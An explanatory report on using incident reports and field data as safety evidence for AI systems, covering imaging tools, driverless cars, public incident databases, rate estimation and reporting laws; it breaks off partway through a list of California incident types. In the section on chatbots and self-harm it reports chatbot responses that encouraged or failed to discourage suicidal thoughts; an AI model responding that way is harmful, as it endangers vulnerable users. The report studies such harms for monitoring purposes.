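# Incident reports and field data as safety evidence for AI systems

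## What are incident reports and field data, and what can they be evidence for?

An AI system that steers a car, sorts hospital scans or controls machinery produces evidence about its safety for as long as people use it. Some of that evidence comes from incident reports, in which a manufacturer, a hospital, a journalist or an injured person describes harm that the system may have contributed to. Field data is everything recorded about a system in real use. It includes crashes and missed diagnoses, but most of it covers miles and scans on which nothing went wrong.

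Incident reports and field data matter to assurance, the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and other hazardous industries often set out the grounds for that confidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in stated conditions. These operating conditions are the places, users, inputs and circumstances the system is approved for. In driving they are called the operational design domain, which might limit a driverless taxi to one city's streets in dry weather. Before release, the evidence in a safety case has to come from tests and analysis. Field evidence comes later, and it can support the argument, weaken it or reveal something it left out.

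### Why tests before release are not enough

A programmer who writes a rule for a braking system can point to the line of code that carries it out, but nobody can do that for a system that learned to recognise blood clots from example scans. Its developer instead measures how well it does on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers, and uses that score to predict how it will perform in use. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble the real ones.

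*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial tool's performance in practice with the manufacturer's validation results. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it, the manufacturer reported a sensitivity (the share of scans with a clot that the tool flags) of 94.9% on 499 validation cases. The research team, based mainly at Emory University, measured 86.8% on 30,678 scans from two years of practice in a 17-facility health system. The tool missed about 430 of the 3,279 scans that showed a clot.

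The tool's sensitivity varied widely around this average, depending on where the clot was. It caught 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main fork of the lung artery, 91.2% of those in the main and lobar branches, and 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. The public summary of the clearance gives no clot locations, so a hospital could not have known what mix of cases produced the 94.9%. At these sensitivities, the same software would score about 89% on a test set with nine main-or-lobar clots for every one in the smallest branches, and 82% on an even split of the two.

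The drop from 94.9% to 86.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals ran the same version that the FDA had cleared, and they call the comparison illustrative. They also left out 8,127 scans of poor quality and 1,685 with inconclusive reports, so their figure covers the more readable part of the workload. A 2025 meta-analysis they cite found a much smaller average drop for tools of this kind, from 91% in internal validation to 89% outside it. How much performance a given tool will lose is hard to predict, so it is worth measuring.

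Rare situations are a harder problem, because a test set may contain none of them. Suppose an unusual anatomy affects one scan in a thousand. The chance that 499 randomly picked cases include no example is 0.999 to the power 499, or about 61%. A hospital group that reads 30,000 scans will see about thirty examples. Random sampling also doesn't help with situations that the developer never thought to sample from. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that testing before release addresses the failures its designers anticipate, while real use adds adversarial attacks and purposes that nobody planned for.

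Test results for an AI system can go out of date as the conditions of its use change. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), which describes deployments at six hospitals, reports that imaging models "degrade silently" as patient populations, scanners and scanning protocols evolve. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends continued monitoring after release, similar to the routine quality control that hospitals already apply to imaging equipment.

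### What counts as an incident

An incident is, broadly, an event that implicates an AI system in harm. Sources disagree about whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of some of these events. Its editors' rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

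The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. The case of the worker who cuts the power is therefore an incident under the database's rules but a hazard under the OECD's.

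Some cases are hard to classify even under one definition. Suppose a triage tool fails to flag a brain bleed, and a radiologist working through the ordinary queue spots it in time. This is a hazard under the OECD's definition. How the database would classify it depends on whether the radiologist counts as an outside intervention or as a safeguard in the hospital's design. Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows, so two careful editors could disagree about which applies.

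*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but states that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Reporting laws add narrower categories. Anyone comparing totals from two collections therefore has to check first whether both count the same kind of event.

### From counts to rates

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or scans read. Calculating a failure rate from a count of incidents requires exposure data, which two of the largest official incident collections in the United States lack.

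The FDA receives over two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions suspected to be caused by medical devices, according to its *MDR Data Files*. But FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates, track rates over time or compare devices, partly because the agency does not know how often each device is used. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports as well.

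The top half of the fraction, the number of errors, is also hard to measure. Counting a diagnostic tool's errors requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case, established independently of the tool. Unlike most crashes, a missed bleed on a scan can go unnoticed. Experts have little time to re-read thousands of scans, so hospitals use the radiologist's written report as a substitute for ground truth. The 86.8% figure for lung clots is based on such reports.

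*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows both the use and the limits of checking an AI tool against radiologists' reports. The study used language models to extract the radiologists' verdicts from reports on 29,766 head scans from fourteen hospitals. A commercial tool had flagged about 4.9% of the scans for bleeding. The radiologists could see the tool's output while dictating, so their verdicts were not independent of it. Human experts checked 1,726 of the reports and found 236 too vague or incomplete to settle whether there was a bleed. The tool's measured agreement with the reference ranged from 0.52 to 0.57 on the same scans, depending on which language models were used, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

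Radiologists also miss things. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two readers and three algorithms examined 3,902 head scans. Experts then reviewed the 385 scans that at least one reader or algorithm had flagged, and confirmed 176 bleeds. Both readers had missed eight of these, which were found only because an algorithm flagged them. The experts did not review the other 3,517 scans, so the results would not include a bleed that both readers and all three algorithms missed.

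### Three uses of field evidence

People ask three different things of field evidence, and the data that settles one of them may be useless for another.

Discovering a hazard that nobody listed takes the least data. If a safety case omits some way of failing, one well-documented event is enough to show the omission, regardless of how much the system has been used, so detail matters more than volume. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon compare AI incident reporting with American banking law, which from 1970 required banks to file a highly structured report on every transaction above $10,000. Criminals learned to move money without triggering the report. A later form, which had free-text fields and covered anything that looked suspicious, was harder to analyse but much better at catching new schemes. Frase and Dixon think AI incident reports from journalists and members of the public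 are similarly inconsistent but likely to catch harms that no one expected.

A single report can give engineers a hazard to examine, but they need to investigate it to establish the mechanism. The AI Incident Database records allegations without deciding whether each one is true, and the FDA cautions that a report about a medical device does not by itself show that the device caused the event.

Estimating how often a known failure happens requires a measure of exposure, a stable definition of the failure, and an estimate of under-reporting, the share of events that never reached the record. If the record holds *n* genuine events over an exposure *E*, and under-reporting is *u*, then the failure rate is *n* / ((1 − *u*) × *E*). If *u* is unknown, *n* / *E* is only a lower bound on the rate. An analyst also can't assume that *u* stays constant. Frase and Dixon observe that public reporting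 tends to peak for new or high-interest topics and then drop, so the count may fall because interest has faded, even if the system fails as often as before.

To check an assumption on which approval rested, someone has to choose in advance what to measure. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that used a model to predict which chronic patients were at risk of hospitalisation. Such a model depends on its inputs keeping the meaning they had during development, so Clalit monitored them. In mid-2023 the monitoring detected a shift in one blood test, for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, which investigators traced to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted that March. Clalit could detect the shift without waiting for a patient to be harmed, and a complaint would probably not have revealed it. The paper does not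 measure whether the predictions got worse, so the example is evidence that an assumption failed, but the resulting harm, if any, is unknown.

An organisation needs to choose its measure before conditions change, so that it can record the baseline needed to detect a shift. It also needs to choose the measure and threshold before seeing the data, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that it passes. Safety engineers use the term "safety performance indicator" for a field measurement that has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in a safety case.

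### Four complaints about a scan-flagging tool

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses a tool that flags urgent head scans so that radiologists read them first. Other scans wait in the ordinary queue. In one year, the group receives four complaints, each about a patient who was treated late after the tool did not flag their brain bleed.

If the tool read 2,000 scans that year, the four complaints amount to one per 500 scans. That rate understates the problem because it includes scans that weren't urgent, which the tool couldn't have missed. If one scan in twenty was urgent, the tool missed at least four of 100 urgent scans. The complaints alone would then show a miss rate of at least 4%, which would justify an immediate review.

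If the tool read 2 million scans and about 100,000 were urgent, four known misses give a miss rate of 0.004%. That is low enough that the group should suspect that its records are incomplete. When researchers checked for misses by the commercial tool for lung clots, they found a rate of 13%.

Suppose nobody checked the scans the tool did not flag. A miss leads to a complaint only if the patient suffers, someone connects the suffering with the delay, and that person reports it. Four misses met all three conditions. The true total could be four or many thousands, and another year of complaints would not narrow it down.

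A modest audit would let the group estimate how many urgent scans were missed. Suppose it picks 1,000 of its 1.9 million unflagged scans at random, has radiologists re-read them, and finds five urgent ones. That implies about 9,500 missed scans in the year, with a plausible range of roughly 3,000 to 22,000 because the sample is small. The complaints would have captured fewer than one miss in 500. Re-reading has its own errors, as the eight bleeds missed by two radiologists show, but the group would know the rough scale of its problem.

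One of the four complaints may be valuable whether the tool read 2,000 scans or 2 million. Perhaps the patient wore a neck brace that tilted the head in the scanner, and the developer had never tested the tool on tilted heads. An engineer could start testing for this new hazard right away.

The group may also have approved the tool on the assumption that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within four hours, so that a miss does little harm. The queue's timestamps, unlike the complaints, are a good test of this assumption if the group decided before launch to track the waiting time and set the wait at which it would act. Using them doesn't require knowing the correct reading of any scan. If a staff shortage pushes the typical wait to nine hours, the approval has lost its basis, even without a complaint all year.

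## What can public AI incident databases show?

The hospital group in that example can at least look up how many scans its tool has read. Public AI incident databases collect events from thousands of systems, and most of the companies behind those systems publish little usage data. The databases also differ in how they find events and in what they count as a single event, so their totals mean little to a reader who doesn't know each database's methods.

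### How the collections find and sort events

The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of those submissions. Most contributors happen to come across a story and pass it on. Human editors then check that the story describes a specific event. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists additions up to the end of July, by which point the incident numbers had reached 1618.

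*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how editors also decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an incident already on file. In one of its examples, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. Two news reports share that entry, although one headline says more than 50 workers were treated and the other says 24 were sent to hospital. The amount of harm also varies widely between entries. One entry covers a report that Discord's moderation system banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, while another covers the alleged wrongful arrest of one woman in Maryland after a facial recognition match.

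The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles that appear to cover the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. Because the software groups articles within a four-day window, a lawsuit filed months after an injury can show up as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues report that the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026. The OECD's own results page has shown a combined total of about 19,565, also in 2026.

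The monitor's total is larger partly because it includes duplicates and general stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is an independent collection that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. It covers disputes as well as harms, and includes automated systems that may not use AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's records and collects no events of its own, so its size depends on that database's. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used records labelled in the same way, about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports as of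 October 2025.

One of these four databases reuses another's records, and the rest draw heavily on the press, so they are not independent sources. An event that appears in several of them may be based on the same few articles.

### Labels for causes and labels for harms

The labels come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has two classification schemes. The causal scheme covers whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The domain scheme sorts risks by type, such as misinformation, discrimination or loss of privacy.

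Two of the records that Atherton lists show why the difference matters. One contains an allegation that OpenAI failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded a woman's suicide, and the other an allegation that an AI-generated video contributed to a teenager's suicide. A health agency estimating the number of deaths linked to AI would want to count these together, but a chatbot developer looking for something to fix would want to separate them, because better chatbot replies would not address the video.

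Incidents with very different harms may also share a cause. A Waymo driverless taxi reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and others reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. An engineer would want to know whether the cars failed in the same way each time, by not recognising that a road was unfit to drive on. If a safety case claims that the car recognises such roads, both records are relevant to that claim.

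Labels for an incident's cause are usually less reliable than labels for its harm. A journalist can establish that someone was hurt, but rarely has the logs needed to explain why the system behaved as it did. A language model that labels the cause from the article has no more evidence than the journalist had.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how many of the harmful events reach the record. If *E* is exposure, *h* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure and *u* is under-reporting, then the expected count is

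*N* = *E* × *h* × (1 − *u*).

This rearrangement of the earlier failure-rate formula shows how an incident count can double while a system becomes safer. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers 10 million miles in its first year, with four harmful events per million miles, and half of these events reach a database, which gains 20 incidents. The next year the fleet covers 40 million miles, the rate halves to two per million, and half of the events are again recorded. The database gains 40 incidents. If journalists also took more interest and the recorded share rose to three quarters, the database would gain 60, triple the first year's count.

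In the United States, crash reports involving driverless cars may have become more numerous but less frequent per mile. Mengesha and colleagues found that federal reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so reports per million miles would have fallen from 9.4 to about 5.4. The mileage figures are rough because they combine a trade association's totals with Waymo's announcements.

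Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident must pass through to appear in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and then the people running the database have to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If 70% of events got through each stage, only about 12% would get through all six. Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be missed than others. A chatbot's shocking answer in English is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, even if it harms far more people.

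The editors' own searches can change the count too. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 in the three months after that. The last increase was 36%, but at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Some of the other additions describe events from 2021 or earlier. Our World in Data charts the database's yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, with a warning that figures for past years may change.

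The OECD adjusts for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI news. By that measure, incidents have become less common even as coverage of them has grown. This helps separate AI incidents from the general growth in AI journalism, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of articles about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

### A test against California's collision reports

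Driverless cars are a rare case where a press-based record can be checked against an official one. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues, including the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, compared those collision reports with the driverless car incidents in the database.

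The researchers took 75 incidents from the database, drawn from 565 press reports between July 2014 and February 2025, and 793 collision reports from California's motor vehicle department. For the period when the two sources overlapped, they counted the events in each month and checked whether the counts rose and fell together. The counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means that two series move in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Because press coverage can lag behind events, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

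They then tried a less demanding test than matching monthly counts. Borrowing from the way health agencies describe epidemics, they defined six phases for a type of incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A simple rule assigned each month to a phase based on how its count compared with the series average and whether the count was rising. If the press record were a good guide, it would put most months in the same phase as the official record.

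The two records agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, given how often each phase appeared in each series. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The database had no incidents in 46 months, and those months could not match because the official series had no month in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The two records agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

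Abraham and colleagues say their comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. Their percentages fit 85 months, so the start date may be wrong. Correcting the error is unlikely to change the unfavorable result for the press record, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to establish the correct dates first.

The researchers also looked for dates when the average level of each series shifted, and found three in the database and five in the official record, with only two in common. They then examined the collision reports of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, which suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. This drop did not show up in the database. The average number of driverless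 car incidents there was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The two records cover different events, so part of the mismatch would remain even if press coverage were good. California's record covers collisions in one state, many of them minor. The database's 75 incidents include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case in which the navigation app Waze was implicated during a wildfire. The database's monthly counts, which range from zero to four, are also noisy, so they would track the official series only loosely even if journalists picked collisions at random.

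A fairer test of coverage would check whether each of the 793 collision reports appears in the database. The totals give a rough upper limit. Even if all 75 incidents were separate California collisions, the database would include fewer than one in ten of the reported collisions. The true share must be lower, because some of the 75 were not collisions.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by California's 23.4 million miles, which gave 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall, which they take as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, because a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were flat. The incidents also came from several jurisdictions and the miles only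 from California, so 1.67 is not really a failure rate for any fleet.

### Would experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no formula can recover the phases from press reports alone, and that a panel of people who know the industry should make the judgement. They show how such a panel might reason about driverless cars without seeing the official collision record. First, it would set aside Tesla's incidents, because a human was supposed to be supervising the car. It would then notice that nearly all the remaining American incidents came from California. If companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, the number of incidents in an established service should depend mainly on miles driven, so the panel would look for when a service began, expanded or stopped.

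The paper identifies three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after October 2023. It argues that two of these mark the start and end of the riskiest period in the official data.

Expertise could plausibly help in this way, but the exercise is weak evidence that it does. The panel was hypothetical, and nobody's judgements were scored. The researchers made the judgements themselves after analysing the collision record, which the imagined panel was not allowed to see. The rise and fall of Cruise was also major news in the industry, so an expert could probably have dated it without the database. The exercise therefore can't separate what the incident reports contributed from what the experts already knew.

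The reasoning also assumes that cars in an established service seldom become more dangerous, but that is one of the things a safety monitor needs to check. If a software update doubled the crash rate, a panel reasoning this way would probably attribute the extra incidents to extra miles. The authors acknowledge that their approach detects changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

Their second case, deepfakes, shows how much the result can depend on the analysts' judgement. They analysed 296 incidents, had no official record to compare them with, and used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for exposure. Their six-phase rule classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", meaning that harm was persistent but under some control. They preferred a simpler scheme that labelled the same months "endemic unmitigated", because nobody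 had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. That may well be the better reading, but it rests on their judgement rather than the incident counts, and a regulator would respond very differently to the two labels.

A proper test of the idea would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit several panels of experts for an industry with a sealed official record, give only some panels the incident reports, and ask all of them to estimate when the risk changed. If the panels with the reports were no more accurate than those without, the database would be adding nothing to what experts already knew.

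### Asking about the direction of change

Mengesha and colleagues set an easier target. Instead of tracking incidents month by month, they ask whether a harm became more or less common, relative to use, between two periods. Dividing the formula for the second period by the formula for the first gives

(*N*₂ / *N*₁) / (*E*₂ / *E*₁) = (*h*₂ / *h*₁) × (1 − *u*₂) / (1 − *u*₁).

If under-reporting stays the same, the last factor is 1 and drops out. A record that misses 90% of events in both periods can then still give the right trend. But publicity, new laws and changes in editors' habits all alter what gets reported.

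The method begins with a monitoring question, which must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. An example is "Among US teenagers who use AI companions, how many are hospitalised for self-harm per year?" "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" is too vague because it specifies none of the four.

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for each period, using the best evidence available, which Mengesha and colleagues rank in four tiers. The first is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, for example by multiplying a census figure by a survey result. If that is impossible, experts give a plausible range. The fourth tier is to abstain, which the analyst must do if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than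 a factor of 100. The conclusion is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

Finally, the analyst compares the two trends and places the result in one of four trajectories, each with a suggested response.

| | Harm per unit of exposure is rising | Harm per unit of exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Mitigating: close monitoring |
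| Exposure is falling | Concentrating: targeted measures | Receding: continue the current strategy |

The estimates are rough, so the analyst also states how far off each one could be, such as a factor of two in either direction. A computer then draws thousands of possible values within those margins and records how often each trajectory comes up. When a trend is nearly flat or its direction is uncertain, some of the probability goes to a fifth outcome, "unclassifiable".

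### The case of chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example is about people in the United States who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

No source records this directly, so they estimated it from partial ones. They calculated that US weekly users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, using published figures on ChatGPT's users, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the proportion of its users in the US. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to every chatbot in both years and got roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024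 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI had also published test results for its models' responses in difficult conversations of this kind. From these, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied these rates by exposure to estimate about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number rose by two thirds while exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. The result is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

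The fall in the harmful share is weaker evidence than it appears that chatbots became safer per conversation. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure percentages, so dividing harm by exposure returns those percentages, averaged over the year. The fall therefore reflects OpenAI's own test results, which the researchers also applied to its competitors. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may be far too high. An average over all users could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers on companion apps, as Mengesha and colleagues themselves point out.

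Incident databases contributed almost nothing to the estimate. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching incidents for 2024, both suicides, and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The others were safety tests and broad reports, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Because of the broad reports, the software put the number of harmful conversations in 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure calls for abstaining when either period has fewer than three matches. Although 2024 had only two, they regard the increase as consistent with their estimate.

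The method is most useful when it cannot classify a trend, because the result shows which data are missing. Mengesha and colleagues found three of their five questions unclassifiable: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For wrongful arrests, a handful of cases are documented each year, but the number of searches by state and local police is unknown. Establishing a trend would require getting that number from the police.

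### Hazards, test scenarios and lower bounds

Public databases are most useful for finding hazards. In March 2026, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly hit a bus shelter in the same city. A third company planning to put robots on pavements can see from these reports that it should test them on glass, even without knowing the crash rate.

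A report can also supply details for the test, such as the lighting, the angle of approach and what the robot did next. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database's editors published a case study on matching past incidents to an organisation's planned use of AI, and argued that the records become more valuable when people use them to prevent a recurrence. The developer still has to reconstruct the scenario, since a news article rarely contains sensor data. Passing the test shows only that the system can handle the reconstructed version.

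The databases can also set a lower bound on harm. If a database contains six genuine, separate cases of a certain injury, at least six occurred, which can be enough to refute a claim that it never happens. But someone has to check the entries first, because allegations may be false, one event may appear several times, and a general article about a problem can be counted as thousands of cases, as happened in the chatbot search.

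Public incident databases give only a lower bound on the number of failures, however many entries they contain. They can't give a failure rate because they record neither exposure nor under-reporting. For the same reason, a developer can't cite a lack of entries as evidence that its product is safe. Exposure figures are usually in the operator's logs, and under-reporting is hard to estimate unless someone has a duty to report every event of a defined kind.

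## Who has to report incidents, and which events do the rules miss?

A legal duty to report can reveal incidents that journalists would never hear of, but companies tend to report little beyond what the rule's wording covers. For example, some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification rules. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

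Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim take this example from a 2023 study by Kesari. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, to see what AI regulators could copy.

### Seven choices behind a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven choices its designers make:

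- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security incidents
- how far events must have gone before they count: a hazard in the system, exposure of that hazard to the outside world, a near miss, or actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
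- what follows a report, such as sharing the information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action

It matters who has to report incidents because people usually complain to whoever sold them the product or service. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If people do the same with AI, a patient harmed by a scan-reading tool will complain to the hospital, and the tool's developer may never find out. American pesticide regulators deal with this by collecting reports from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories.

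Several overlapping reporting channels can together produce a nearly complete record. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the US aviation regulator, through one main system and at least ten smaller ones. An analyst can use that estimate to approximate the total number of collisions by dividing the reported count by 0.91. The public AI incident databases have no such estimate.

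A company also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that relied only on its monitors could comply with a reporting law in good faith and still miss a large share of its incidents.

### Mandatory and confidential reporting

Mandatory reporting rules usually cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. They can also change how companies behave. Kesari found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the requirement deterred careless practices. But people who expect a fine or a lawsuit have good reason to describe an event as narrowly as they can.

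Confidential voluntary systems give up some accountability to get more candid reports. The usual model is American aviation, where crews send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The railways copied this system, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete intensely and guard technical details that an investigator would need. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A voluntary system might still collect useful accounts of hazards, but its totals would depend heavily on who chose to join.

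CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report through a separate channel. A central authority would set minimum requirements for all three, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. A follow-up CSET paper lists what every mandatory report should contain, including the severity of the harm, technical data and the circumstances.

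A shared format would let analysts check one reporting channel against another. Suppose companies report 60 serious injuries in a year, the public reports 40, and 24 appear in both sets. The companies reported 24 of the public's 40, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all serious injuries, the true total is about 100, and another 24 injuries reached neither channel. Well-publicised injuries are likely to reach both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. This is still better than using a single channel, which gives no estimate of under-reporting.

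### What the law requires

The main rules in the European Union, California and New York differ in whom they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
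| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models, to the state | California's definition | Reportedly 72 hours |

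Sidhu and colleagues set out the Article 73 deadlines and the two American definitions, and Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the codified text of California's definition. This report's only source for New York's 72-hour figure is a commentary, Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, so companies should check the figure against the statute.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition doesn't cover near misses. Providers that fail to report a serious incident can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

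Article 72 is broader than Article 73. It requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. That could produce evidence about ordinary operation as well as harm. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Articles 72 and 73 apply to the providers of those systems, so they will probably yield few reports before those dates.

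The European Commission has been drafting guidance on how Article 73 applies in practice. It consulted on a draft and a reporting template from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in January 2026.

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

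- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
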